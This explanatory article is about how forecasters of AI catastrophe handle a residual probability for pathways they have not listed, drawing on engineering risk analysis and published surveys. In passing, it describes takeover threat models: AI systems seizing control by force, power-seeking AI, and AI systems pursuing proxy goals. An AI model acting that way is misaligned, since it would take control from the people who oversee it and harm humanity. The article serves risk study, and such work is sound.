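# The probability of unlisted outcomes in AI risk forecasts

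## What a list of AI risk pathways leaves out

A forecast of AI catastrophe is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a specified, very large harm by a specified date. Forecasters usually list pathways by which AI could lead to that harm, which other writers call scenarios or threat models, then give each pathway a probability and add the probabilities up. No such list is complete, so the sum leaves out catastrophes of the same kind that happen in some other way. An entry covering these is called the residual. People who work on risk disagree about whether the residual should be given a probability at all, and about how large that probability should be.

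Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that, before the end of 2040, AI is a main cause of an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's people. She lists five pathways to such an event.

| Pathway | Probability by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|
| AI systems seize control from the people running them and use force to keep it | 2.5% |
| People use AI to design a pathogen and release it on purpose | 1.5% |
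| An AI system in a military chain of command sets off a nuclear war | 1.0% |
| Attackers use AI to shut down power and food supplies across several continents | 0.5% |
| States and companies hand the economy to AI systems step by step, until most people cannot get what they need to live | 0.5% |
| Listed pathways together | 6.0% |
| Everything else (the residual) | still blank |

The forecast concerns the first event of this size. If an event fits two rows, the forecaster counts it under whichever began earlier. For example, if AI systems start a nuclear war while seizing control, the event belongs in the top row. The rows therefore never overlap, and their probabilities can be added. The figures only illustrate the arithmetic and aren't based on evidence.

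The remaining 94% includes both the chance that no such catastrophe happens and the chance that one comes by a route outside the five rows. Anyone who quotes 6% as the overall risk is in effect assigning zero probability to those other routes.

### Risk as a set of triplets

Engineers met this difficulty well before AI forecasters did, and the usual starting point is a definition by two American risk consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet: a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x. The risk is then the whole set of triplets:

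R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) later gave an example of one triplet, a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01% that causes $100,000 of damage and two injuries. In the AI forecast, each row supplies a scenario (s) and a probability (p). The consequence (x) hardly varies, because the forecast defines the harm as the death of at least one person in ten.

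Kaplan and Garrick use "probability" to mean a degree of confidence, which they calibrate with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. If you call an event 6% likely, you are as confident that it will happen as you would be of drawing a coupon numbered 60 or less while blindfolded. This is the only meaning of probability that suits an AI catastrophe, because it can apply to something that happens once or never.

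They also point out that a "scenario" is really a category of scenarios. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. Analysts should choose categories that don't overlap, and those in the invented forecast don't.

The objection to this approach came out of a controversy over nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, published the *Reactor Safety Study*, a pioneering attempt to calculate the probability and consequences of reactor accidents. As Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase it, one line of criticism was that the true list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so every analysis is incomplete. The critic worries about the missing scenarios, "those you haven't thought of", and will never trust the result, however careful the work.

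Part of their reply is that the gap alone is not enough reason to reject reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. That is correct, but the gaps may differ in size. *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018), a paper on space systems, notes that the known causes of accidents can be a small fraction of all causes, "especially for new systems". If so, incompleteness is a stronger objection to a new technology than to a familiar one.

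Kaplan and Garrick nevertheless accept that the critic has found a real fault in the formalism. They repair it by adding a category, s(N+1), called "other", which contains every scenario not already on the list and so makes the set logically complete. They admit that this looks like "a logical trick", but they argue that it replaces an unanswerable complaint with the ordinary question of what probability to give s(N+1). They add that there is always some evidence on that question, even if it is only that no such scenario has occurred yet.

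Adding the new category helps less with the third member of the triplet, the consequence. Kaplan and Garrick include a consequence for the category in their formula but discuss only its frequency, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure the damage done by scenarios that nobody has described. Using a fixed threshold of harm in an AI forecast mostly avoids this problem. If the threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, an unlisted event that kills that many people counts, and the forecaster doesn't need to know how it does so.

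In his later paper, Kaplan writes a small "c", for "complete", after the set of scenarios, explaining that the analyst wants all the possible scenarios "or at least all the important ones". He also adds a scenario S(0), in which everything goes as planned. Let r be the number missing from the last row of the invented forecast. With S(0) included, the five listed pathways together have a probability of 6%, the residual has r, and no catastrophe has 94% − r. Each percentage point the forecaster adds to the residual therefore lowers the probability of no catastrophe by one point and leaves the five listed rows unchanged.

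### Residual probability and residual share

There are two ways to express the size of the residual, and they are easy to confuse. The residual probability is r itself, the probability that the stated harm occurs by a route not on the list. The residual share is the probability that the route was an unlisted one, given that the harm occurred. In the invented forecast:

residual share = r / (6% + r)

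If r is 2%, the total risk is 8% and the share is 2/8, or 25%. A forecaster who puts "25% on something else" could therefore mean a total risk of 8%, if the 25% is the share, or almost four times that, 31%, if it is the residual probability.

The formula r = 6% × share / (1 − share) converts a share back into a probability. The residual r rises slowly when the share is small and quickly when it is large. A share of 10% gives an r of about 0.7%, 50% gives 6%, 75% gives 18%, and 90% gives 54%. If two people agree that most of the risk lies off the list, but one puts the share at 75% and the other at 90%, their estimates of total risk are 24% and 60%.

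The two measures also behave differently when the listed probabilities change. Suppose the forecaster lowers the combined probability of her five pathways to 3%. If she holds the share at 25%, the residual probability falls from 2% to 1%. If she holds the residual probability at 2%, the share rises to 40%. Which is right depends on why she lowered the estimate. News that AI systems are safer in general is a reason to lower both the listed and residual probabilities, while news about one pathogen or one weapons system has little bearing on pathways she has not described.

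Everett and Dezfuli use a "completeness factor", which is the known probability divided by the total, or one minus the residual share. In a worked example, they give it an average of 0.3, meaning that the analysts have found about 30% of the risk. That factor would put the invented forecast's total at 20% and its residual at 14%. They chose 0.3 to illustrate the method, so it isn't evidence about AI.

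### What an "other" entry may hold

Much of the residual may consist of things people have already thought of. NUREG-1855, the NRC's guidance on uncertainty in risk analyses (revised in 2017), uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for uncertainty about contributors to risk that the analysis leaves out. It divides these into contributors that analysts know about but did not include and contributors that they do not know about.

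Analysts leave out some risks they know about. They may have no method for analysing a risk, or experts may disagree about how to model it, as they do for ageing equipment and the effects of how an organisation is run. Other risks look negligible or would cost too much to model. A nuclear plant's analysts may not have done an earthquake analysis, or may have chosen not to model accidents that happen while the reactor is shut down. Similarly, an AI forecaster may well have thought of a conventional war between great powers over the supply of AI chips, and dropped it because she had no idea how to estimate its probability. That pathway is then part of her residual, although she could already add it to her list.

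Nobody can give an example of an unconceived pathway, because describing one would make it conceived. For contributors that analysts know about, the NRC recommends a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that they cannot matter much. It says this approach does not work for unknown contributors, and for those it relies on safety margins and similar methods. The two categories are not cleanly separated, since the guidance's examples of known omissions include phenomena left out because analysts had not recognised that they might exist.

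The residual also includes listed pathways that unfold in ways their descriptions exclude. The second row of the forecast covers people who release a pathogen on purpose. If an automated laboratory designs a pathogen and then leaks it, with nobody intending harm, the event closely resembles that row but falls outside it. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), a review of the 1975 study, notes the same problem in engineering, where a diagram may allow a valve only two states, open and closed, while a real valve sometimes leaks.

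The size of the residual depends partly on wording. If the forecaster deletes "on purpose", the second row then includes the laboratory leak, so the listed total rises and the residual falls by the same amount, even though the actual danger hasn't changed.

### Fault trees, event trees and probabilistic risk assessment

Much of the evidence about incomplete lists comes from engineering, where analysts use two kinds of diagram and a larger method that combines them.

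A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The analyst writes the failure at the top and works backwards, linking causes with gates: an AND gate where all the causes below it must occur, an OR gate where any one is enough. A small tree in Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA, has D fail if A fails and either B or C fails as well. Let D be a reactor's emergency cooling, A the main pump, B the backup pump and C the backup's power supply, with invented failure probabilities of 10%, 2% and 3%. If the failures are independent, A and B fail together with probability 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, and A and C with probability 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003. The usual practice is to add these, which gives 0.005, or one chance in 200. (The exact answer is 0.00494, because the sum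 counts the case where all three fail twice.)

That figure covers only pumps and power. Debris in the water intake would also stop the cooling, but this tree omits it. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that the faults in a tree are "not exhaustive", since the analyst includes only those judged realistic. Everett and Dezfuli would add a branch for "unknown failure causes" and join it to the others through an OR gate, which amounts to adding s(N+1) to the diagram. If that branch has a probability of 0.002, the probability that cooling fails rises to about 0.007.

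An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe. The analyst draws a fork at each system that ought to respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. In the NRC's glossary entry *Event tree*, every sequence ends in either a safe recovery or damage to the reactor core. If a pipe bursts once in a hundred years and the emergency cooling then fails with probability 0.005, that sequence has a frequency of 0.01 × 0.005 per year, or once in 20,000 years. The 0.005 has to be the probability of failure after a burst pipe, which may be higher than on an ordinary day.

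Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines them. According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts name the outcome they want to prevent, identify the initiating events, estimate how often each occurs, and work out which combinations of failures lead from those events to the outcome. Event trees supply the sequences, and fault trees supply the probability that each system fails. Analysts then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end the same way. NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* distinguishes three levels of result: how often the core is damaged, how often radioactivity escapes from the plant, and how the escape affects people and land. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a PRA for the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

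Even a large tree of possible accidents can be incomplete. Lewis and colleagues judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, but they found it "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when drawing such trees. They asked instead for reasonable assurance that the omissions are small. That assurance is much harder to give for AI catastrophe, because forecasters have nothing like the drawings and parts list that a reactor engineer can check a tree against.

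### The forecaster's tasks, in order

Before filling in the last row, for unlisted outcomes, the forecaster can look at what other forecasters have put in theirs. She then has to decide whether to write a number at all, because some philosophers of science hold that nobody can support a probability for a catch-all hypothesis, the hypothesis that every theory so far proposed is false. If she goes ahead, she first adds the pathways she knew about but left off the list, and words the last row so that a later reader can tell what belongs in it.

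She will need to correct her first guess at r for the biases people show when they assign probabilities to a list that ends in "other". She can compare it with engineering analyses that accidents later showed to be incomplete, and with scenario exercises that omitted the outcome that occurred. She can also check it with statistical methods that use the number of past surprises or the number of years without one. She then adds r to the 6% and decides in advance how to change both figures when somebody names a sixth pathway.

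## What published AI risk forecasts do with unlisted pathways

Few people who publish forecasts of AI catastrophe give a probability for unlisted pathways. Some estimate the risk from only one pathway. Others ask experts for the total risk from AI, so any allowance for unlisted pathways can't be separated from the rest of the estimate. One group of philosophers has tried to divide up the possibilities so that none are left unlisted.

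### Forecasts with an "other" entry

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and AI governance how an AI catastrophe would come about. They wrote to 135 people and received 75 replies. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's future, and to divide the probability among six options:

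- One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. (The surveyors called this "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book.)
- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and once the systems are capable enough, humanity dies out or permanently loses all influence over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
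- Humans fight a war that would not have become an existential catastrophe without advances in AI.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI, other than in such a war.
- Other scenarios.

The median for "other scenarios" was 20%, compared with 10% to 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and the mean was 25%, compared with 15% to 18%. Because these estimates are conditional on the catastrophe happening, the 20% and 25% are residual shares. With the invented forecast's listed total of 6%, a residual share of 20% gives a residual probability of 1.5%.

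The respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as one can be about a fair die). They also disagreed widely. The middle half of the answers spanned at least 15 percentage points for every option. A form with six boxes may also bias each answer towards one-sixth, or about 17%, which isn't far below 20%.

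Some of the 20% assigned to "other" scenarios covered pathways that respondents had already thought of, and some respondents described them. Most of these scenarios had no public write-up, and the rest had received less study than the five on the form. A longer list would have moved them out of "other". Almost all the listed scenarios apart from "Superintelligence" had become prominent only in the four years or so before the survey, so a survey of the same design in 2016 would probably have left most of them under "other".

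The philosopher Toby Ord also published a separate figure, though for a wider question. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years from each of several causes. He gave 1 in 10 to AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change. Two more rows cover everything else that humans might cause, with 1 in 50 for "other" risks and 1 in 30 for "unforeseen" ones. This is close to the NRC's division between omissions that analysts know about and those they don't. Ord put the total risk at about 1 in 6, so the unforeseen row makes up roughly a fifth of it.

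Ord supported his 1 in 30 estimate for unforeseen risks with a thought experiment about scientists in 1930 listing the dangers of the next hundred years. They would have missed nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered fission until 1938, and engineered pandemics, because genetic engineering dates from the 1960s. His main reason for not going higher is that he expects humanity to take more care over such risks by the time new ones appear.

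Ord's figure can't serve as the residual in an AI forecast, however, because it covers technologies and dangers of every kind. If a hostile AI system killed people by a method nobody had imagined, the event would count toward his 1 in 10 estimate for AI.

Five years earlier, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong published a similar table that gave "unknown consequences" a probability of 0.1% over a hundred years. Both numbers are judgements, and Ord's is more than thirty times as large.

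### One pathway multiplied out

Joe Carlsmith was a philosopher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy when he wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke one pathway into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation | 65% | 65% |
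| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do so but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

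Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% is the probability that all six premises hold. It excludes any catastrophe that AI could cause if one of them is false. For example, the third premise could be false because developers find it fairly easy to build AI systems that do what their owners want. An owner could then use such a system to design a deadly pathogen, and the 5% does not include the probability of that outcome.

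Of the five rows in the invented forecast, only the top one, in which AI systems seize control, clearly falls within Carlsmith's premises. A nuclear war that begins with an error in a military AI system does not, nor does an attack by people on power and food supplies. He also leaves out anything after 2070 and any disaster from which humanity recovers, however many people die. Carlsmith states clearly that he is studying only misaligned power-seeking, so anyone who quotes his 5% as the risk from AI as a whole is mistaken.

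In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The new figure covered the same pathway and included no allowance for others. His original estimate would rise to just under 10% if someone now treated the first two premises as certain and left his probabilities for the other four unchanged.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, thinks that arguments of this form make catastrophe look less likely than it is. In his essay *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he argued that a good outcome needs many things to go right together. A workable plan for using advanced AI safely has to exist, and a leading developer has to adopt it. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals) in time. The developer's organisation has to function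 well enough to carry out the plan. Failure at any one of these points is enough for ruin, which makes ruin a disjunctive claim (one whose parts are joined by "or").

In terms of fault trees, Carlsmith placed his premises under an AND gate, while Soares placed the causes of ruin under an OR gate. The choice makes a large difference. If survival needs five independent things to go right and each has an 80% chance, humanity survives with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the risk of ruin is 67%. (These numbers are illustrative and are not Soares's.)

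Soares's argument is a good reason to expect the total risk to exceed the product for any single route, but it does not establish by how much. His requirements may be correlated, since a world careful enough to meet one is more likely to meet the next, and a calculation that treats them as independent then overstates the risk. His list may also be incomplete, because humanity might survive without meeting one of the requirements, by some means he did not consider. Such an omission makes his estimate of the risk too high, whereas an unlisted route to catastrophe makes Carlsmith's too low as an estimate of total risk.

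### Surveys that ask for the total

A forecaster can avoid listing pathways by asking people for the probability of catastrophe from any AI cause. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues questions of this kind. In one version, they asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, reports that 1,321 of the researchers answered it, with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

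Those answers date from October 2023, and no later wave seems to have appeared. The *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, mentions a 2024 wave with results "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 researchers as its human comparison. It put the same question to 241 language models. Their median estimate was 10%, and nine-tenths of the estimates were between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from much of the same text, including human estimates of this risk, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

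An answer about any AI cause includes unlisted pathways by definition, but the person giving it may not have allowed for them. One respondent might picture a single story of machine takeover and give it 5%, while another gives that story 3% and adds 2% for everything else. Both would answer 5%, though only the second allowed for other pathways. The choice of respondents can also affect the result far more than any plausible allowance for unlisted pathways. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, audience members who answered a slightly altered version of the question gave a mean of 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend.

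More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That is close to the threshold in the invented forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives the following probabilities:

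| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Calculating one overall figure would require the probability of each scenario. LEAP's best-known number on this comes from an earlier wave, in which the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most closely resembled the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after criticism. The phrase "most closely" also makes a "none of these" option unnecessary, because every possible 2030 resembles one of the scenarios more than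 the others.

The same wave included a question about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. When forecasters explained their answers, they most often mentioned errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The Forecasting Research Institute does not report a probability for each pathway, so readers cannot add them up and compare the sum with the overall forecast.

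### Reading off a residual by subtraction

If a forecast gives both a total risk and the risk from each listed pathway, readers can subtract to find the probability left for unlisted pathways. If the invented forecaster had said, before making her list, that the risk from any AI cause was 9%, then her five rows, which add up to 6%, would leave a residual probability of 3%. The subtraction works because both figures come from one person and her rows don't overlap.

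It does not work on a group's medians. Suppose three people each assign probabilities to pathways A and B, and exactly 1% to everything else.

| | Pathway A | Pathway B | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1% | 8% | 1% | 10% |
| Second person | 8% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Third person | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% | 10% |

Subtracting the medians for A and B from the median total gives a residual of 8%, eight times the probability anyone gives to unlisted pathways. If the third person instead gives 8% to both A and B, their medians become 8% each, the median total stays at 10%, and the residual is −6%. Using means instead of medians gives the correct residual of 1% in both cases.

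In the 2020 survey by Clarke and his colleagues, three scenarios involve AI systems with the wrong goals. The separate medians for these scenarios add up to at most 37.5%, but the median of respondents' totals for the three was 50%.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, looks better suited to estimating unlisted risks by subtraction, because it asked experts and superforecasters about both named causes and all causes together. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the experts' medians were 20% from any cause, 12% from AI and 8% from nuclear war. The AI and nuclear medians add up to the full 20%, leaving nothing for pandemics or anything unforeseen. The superforecasters' medians were about 9%, 2% and 4%, leaving about 3% for all other causes. Neither remainder means much, because the participants disagreed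 so widely. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, even without the seven people who answered zero.

In the 2026 LEAP wave, the Forecasting Research Institute properly calculated AI's share of the risk for each respondent before taking the median. The median expert attributes 67% of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some respondents gave AI a high share because they could hardly imagine a catastrophe in which AI played no part, while others regarded the main non-AI dangers as separate from AI.

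Even when done correctly, subtracting the AI risk from the total risk from all causes leaves the risk from pandemics, wars and other events that do not involve AI. The risk from unlisted AI pathways, which an AI forecaster needs, is still part of the AI figure. To isolate it, a surveyor would have to ask the same people for the total risk from AI and the probability of each named AI pathway, and give them a rule for counting events that fit two pathways.

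The researcher survey by Grace and colleagues came close to this, and its results show another problem. Some respondents received a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. That is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so its probability should be lower. But the median was 10%, twice the median for the broad question, and the mean was also higher, at 19.4%. Subtracting the narrower estimate from the broader one again gives a negative residual. Different people answered the two questions, and naming a cause may have made it seem more likely.

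Other researchers collect probabilities for individual risks but don't give a total. Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts rated 24 risks and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if organisations add no new safeguards. An outcome counts as catastrophic if, for example, it causes more than a million deaths or $100 billion of losses, which is a lower threshold than the other forecasts use. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also counts intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms.

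The list has no "other" entry, and readers can't calculate one from the published figures. Eighteen risks are above 10% each, for a total of more than 180%. Even if organisations take cost-effective precautions, five risks stay above 10% and the other 19 above 5%, for a total of more than 145%. The totals can exceed 100% because the 24 risks overlap and more than one catastrophe can happen in five years. The problem with medians doesn't apply here, because these figures are means. As an example of overlap, a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen would fit the entries on weapon development and dangerous capabilities. If a developer had released the system too early to beat a rival, the attack would also fit the entry on competitive dynamics.

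A reader can't calculate the total probability without knowing how much the risks overlap. If 18 risks had a probability of exactly 10% each and always occurred together, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10%. If they were independent, it would be 85%. But entries as broad as "governance failure" and "AI pursuing its own goals" would cover many pathways that nobody has described yet, so this list may well leave out less than a list of five precise scenarios.

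### A logical partition

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from two premises instead of listing routes to catastrophe. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, meaning capable of threatening humanity's survival. The second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" includes extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. The argument covers the next few thousand years.

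If both premises are true, AI destroys humanity, and if either is false, humanity survives AI. This is a logical partition, a division of outcomes by a statement and its denial, so it covers every outcome. The philosophers deliberately ignore whether destruction would come through weapons, a virus or gradual economic change. The second premise therefore already includes methods that nobody has imagined, and they don't need to be listed separately.

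To reach a number, they list ways in which the premises could fail, which they call survival stories. In a "technical plateau", scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. Under "alignment", extremely powerful systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. Under "oversight", some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, so the probability is a product:

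P(destruction) = (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o)

Here t, c, a and o are the probabilities that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each given that the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the result for several hypothetical forecasters.

| Forecaster | t | c | a | o | AI destroys humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
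| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

(They also give a range of 24% to 81% for someone who puts each chance between 5% and 25%, but the lower end should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%.)

"AI Survival Stories" does not settle on one row of its table of risk estimates, but it calls the strong optimist's confidence unjustified and argues for a risk of at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, extremely powerful AI has at least a 20% chance of arriving. Keeping the overall risk below 5% then requires alignment or oversight to succeed more than 75% of the time.

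Unlike the split into two premises, the split into four survival stories leaves gaps. A long economic collapse could halt AI development with no scientific barrier and no ban. Rival AI systems with destructive goals might keep one another in check without human oversight. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that they only assume the four stories are exhaustive, and suggest that readers could add an option for "other survival stories". The residual in this method therefore consists of unlisted ways to survive, and leaving it out makes the estimated risk too high.

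If a fifth story would succeed with probability q when the other four fail, adding it multiplies the risk by 1 − q. If q is 20%, the moderate optimist's risk estimate falls from 6.25% to 5%. Reaching the strong optimist's 0.01% would require a q above 99.8%. This supports the philosophers' view that adding such stories would not justify strong optimism.

Estimating the inputs is a harder problem. A forecaster who gives alignment a 50% chance has presumably pictured some ways it could fail, but her estimate may not account for the ways she hasn't pictured, even though the definition includes them. She no longer has a blank row to remind her of them, and what she fails to imagine now affects the probabilities she gives to the four stories.

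### The forecasts compared

These forecasts concern different outcomes over different periods, so the sizes of the figures are not directly comparable.

| Forecast | Outcome | Figure | Treatment of unlisted pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | An unlisted scenario, given an existential catastrophe from AI | Median 20%, mean 25% | Separate entry |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks within 100 years | 1 in 30 | Separate entry, for all technologies |
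| Pamlin and Armstrong | Existential catastrophe from "unknown consequences" within 100 years | 0.1% | Separate entry, for all causes |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5%, later above 10% | No entry |
| MIT | Catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of them | No entry, and the listed risks overlap |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or disempowerment from any AI advances | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Inside the total |
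| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Medians of 12% (experts) and 2% (superforecasters) | Inside the AI figure |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Expert medians of 2% (slow progress) and 10% (rapid) | Inside the AI figure |
| Cappelen and colleagues | AI destroys humanity within a few thousand years | 0.01% to 66%, depending on the inputs | Included by definition, but unlisted ways to survive are missing |

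## Whether to give the residual a number at all

The last row of the invented forecast is still blank, and the forecaster may have good reason to leave it that way. Philosophers of science have long argued over whether anyone can defend a probability for the catch-all hypothesis that every theory proposed so far is false. If nobody can, a probability for the residual is hard to defend too, because the residual also covers possibilities that the forecaster can't describe.

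### Bayes' theorem with a catch-all

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, applies it to the nineteenth-century dispute over light. One theory held that light consists of particles (H₁), another that it consists of waves (H₂). Since both could be false, Salmon adds a third hypothesis, C, for which he takes the name "catchall" from the philosopher Abner Shimony. For a piece of evidence E, the theorem gives:

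P(H₂ | E) = P(H₂) P(E | H₂) / [P(H₁) P(E | H₁) + P(H₂) P(E | H₂) + P(C) P(E | C)]

P(H₂) is the prior, the probability of the wave theory before the evidence comes in. P(E | H₂) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing that evidence if the wave theory is true. The denominator adds up the probabilities of every way the evidence could have come about, so it has to include C.

The prior, P(C), is hard to set because someone has to judge how likely it is that every stated theory is wrong. The likelihood, P(E | C), is harder still. A physicist can calculate from the wave theory how light should fall behind an obstacle, but nobody can calculate it from "some other theory" without knowing which one. Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, quotes Salmon's verdict that finding this likelihood is "utterly intractable", since it would mean predicting the future history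 of science.

A forecaster faces these difficulties at different times. To fill in her last row today, she needs only a prior, r. She needs the likelihood later, when something happens and she wants to revise her forecast.

Suppose she has set r at 2%. Her three hypotheses are then a catastrophe by a listed pathway (6%), a catastrophe by an unlisted one (2%) and no catastrophe by the end of 2040 (92%). An AI system then causes a serious accident. She thinks such an accident had a 30% chance if a listed catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if no catastrophe is. But she can't say how likely it was if an unlisted catastrophe is coming, because she doesn't know what would happen before one.

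| Assumed chance of the accident, given an unlisted catastrophe | Listed pathways, revised | Residual, revised | No catastrophe, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.3% | 0.2% | 83.5% |
| 10% | 16.1% | 1.8% | 82.1% |
| 50% | 15.0% | 8.3% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 71.9% |

The residual ranges from 0.2% to 14%, and the total risk from 16.5% to 28%, although the accident and all her other figures are the same in every row.

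### Barnard, Savage and "something else"

The statistician George Barnard raised this problem in a discussion published in 1962. He argued that probabilities add up to one only if the list of hypotheses is complete, and that no scientist can ever complete it. His main opponent was Leonard Savage, who advocated treating probabilities as degrees of belief. *G.A. Barnard*, a post on the philosophy of statistics blog Error Statistics, reprints the exchange.

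Savage replied that anyone can complete a list by adding "something else". He conceded that the probability of the data given "something else" would be particularly vague. But he thought the probability of "something else" itself was usually "definitely very small", and that the method works if you can believe this in good faith.

Whether an AI forecaster can leave the residual without a number depends on what she compares it with. Suppose she gives 92% to no catastrophe, 6% to the listed catastrophes and 2% to the residual. The residual is tiny beside the 92%, but it is a third of the listed total. That matters because she set out to estimate the size of the risk.

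Barnard pressed the point about likelihood by asking for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Dennis Lindley, who sided with Savage, suggested reading every probability as conditional on the hypotheses proposed so far, and bringing in new ones as people thought of them. Maurice Bartlett objected that a new hypothesis would then have a probability of zero one day and more than zero the next. Lindley replied that it had a small probability all along, which he called ε. Barnard said that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance" and pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1.

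Savage used the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal, as an example of conditional probability. Asking for the melting point assumes that californium has one, but it might turn straight into vapour or soften gradually like glass. A scientist can still work out probabilities for the melting point on the condition that there is one.

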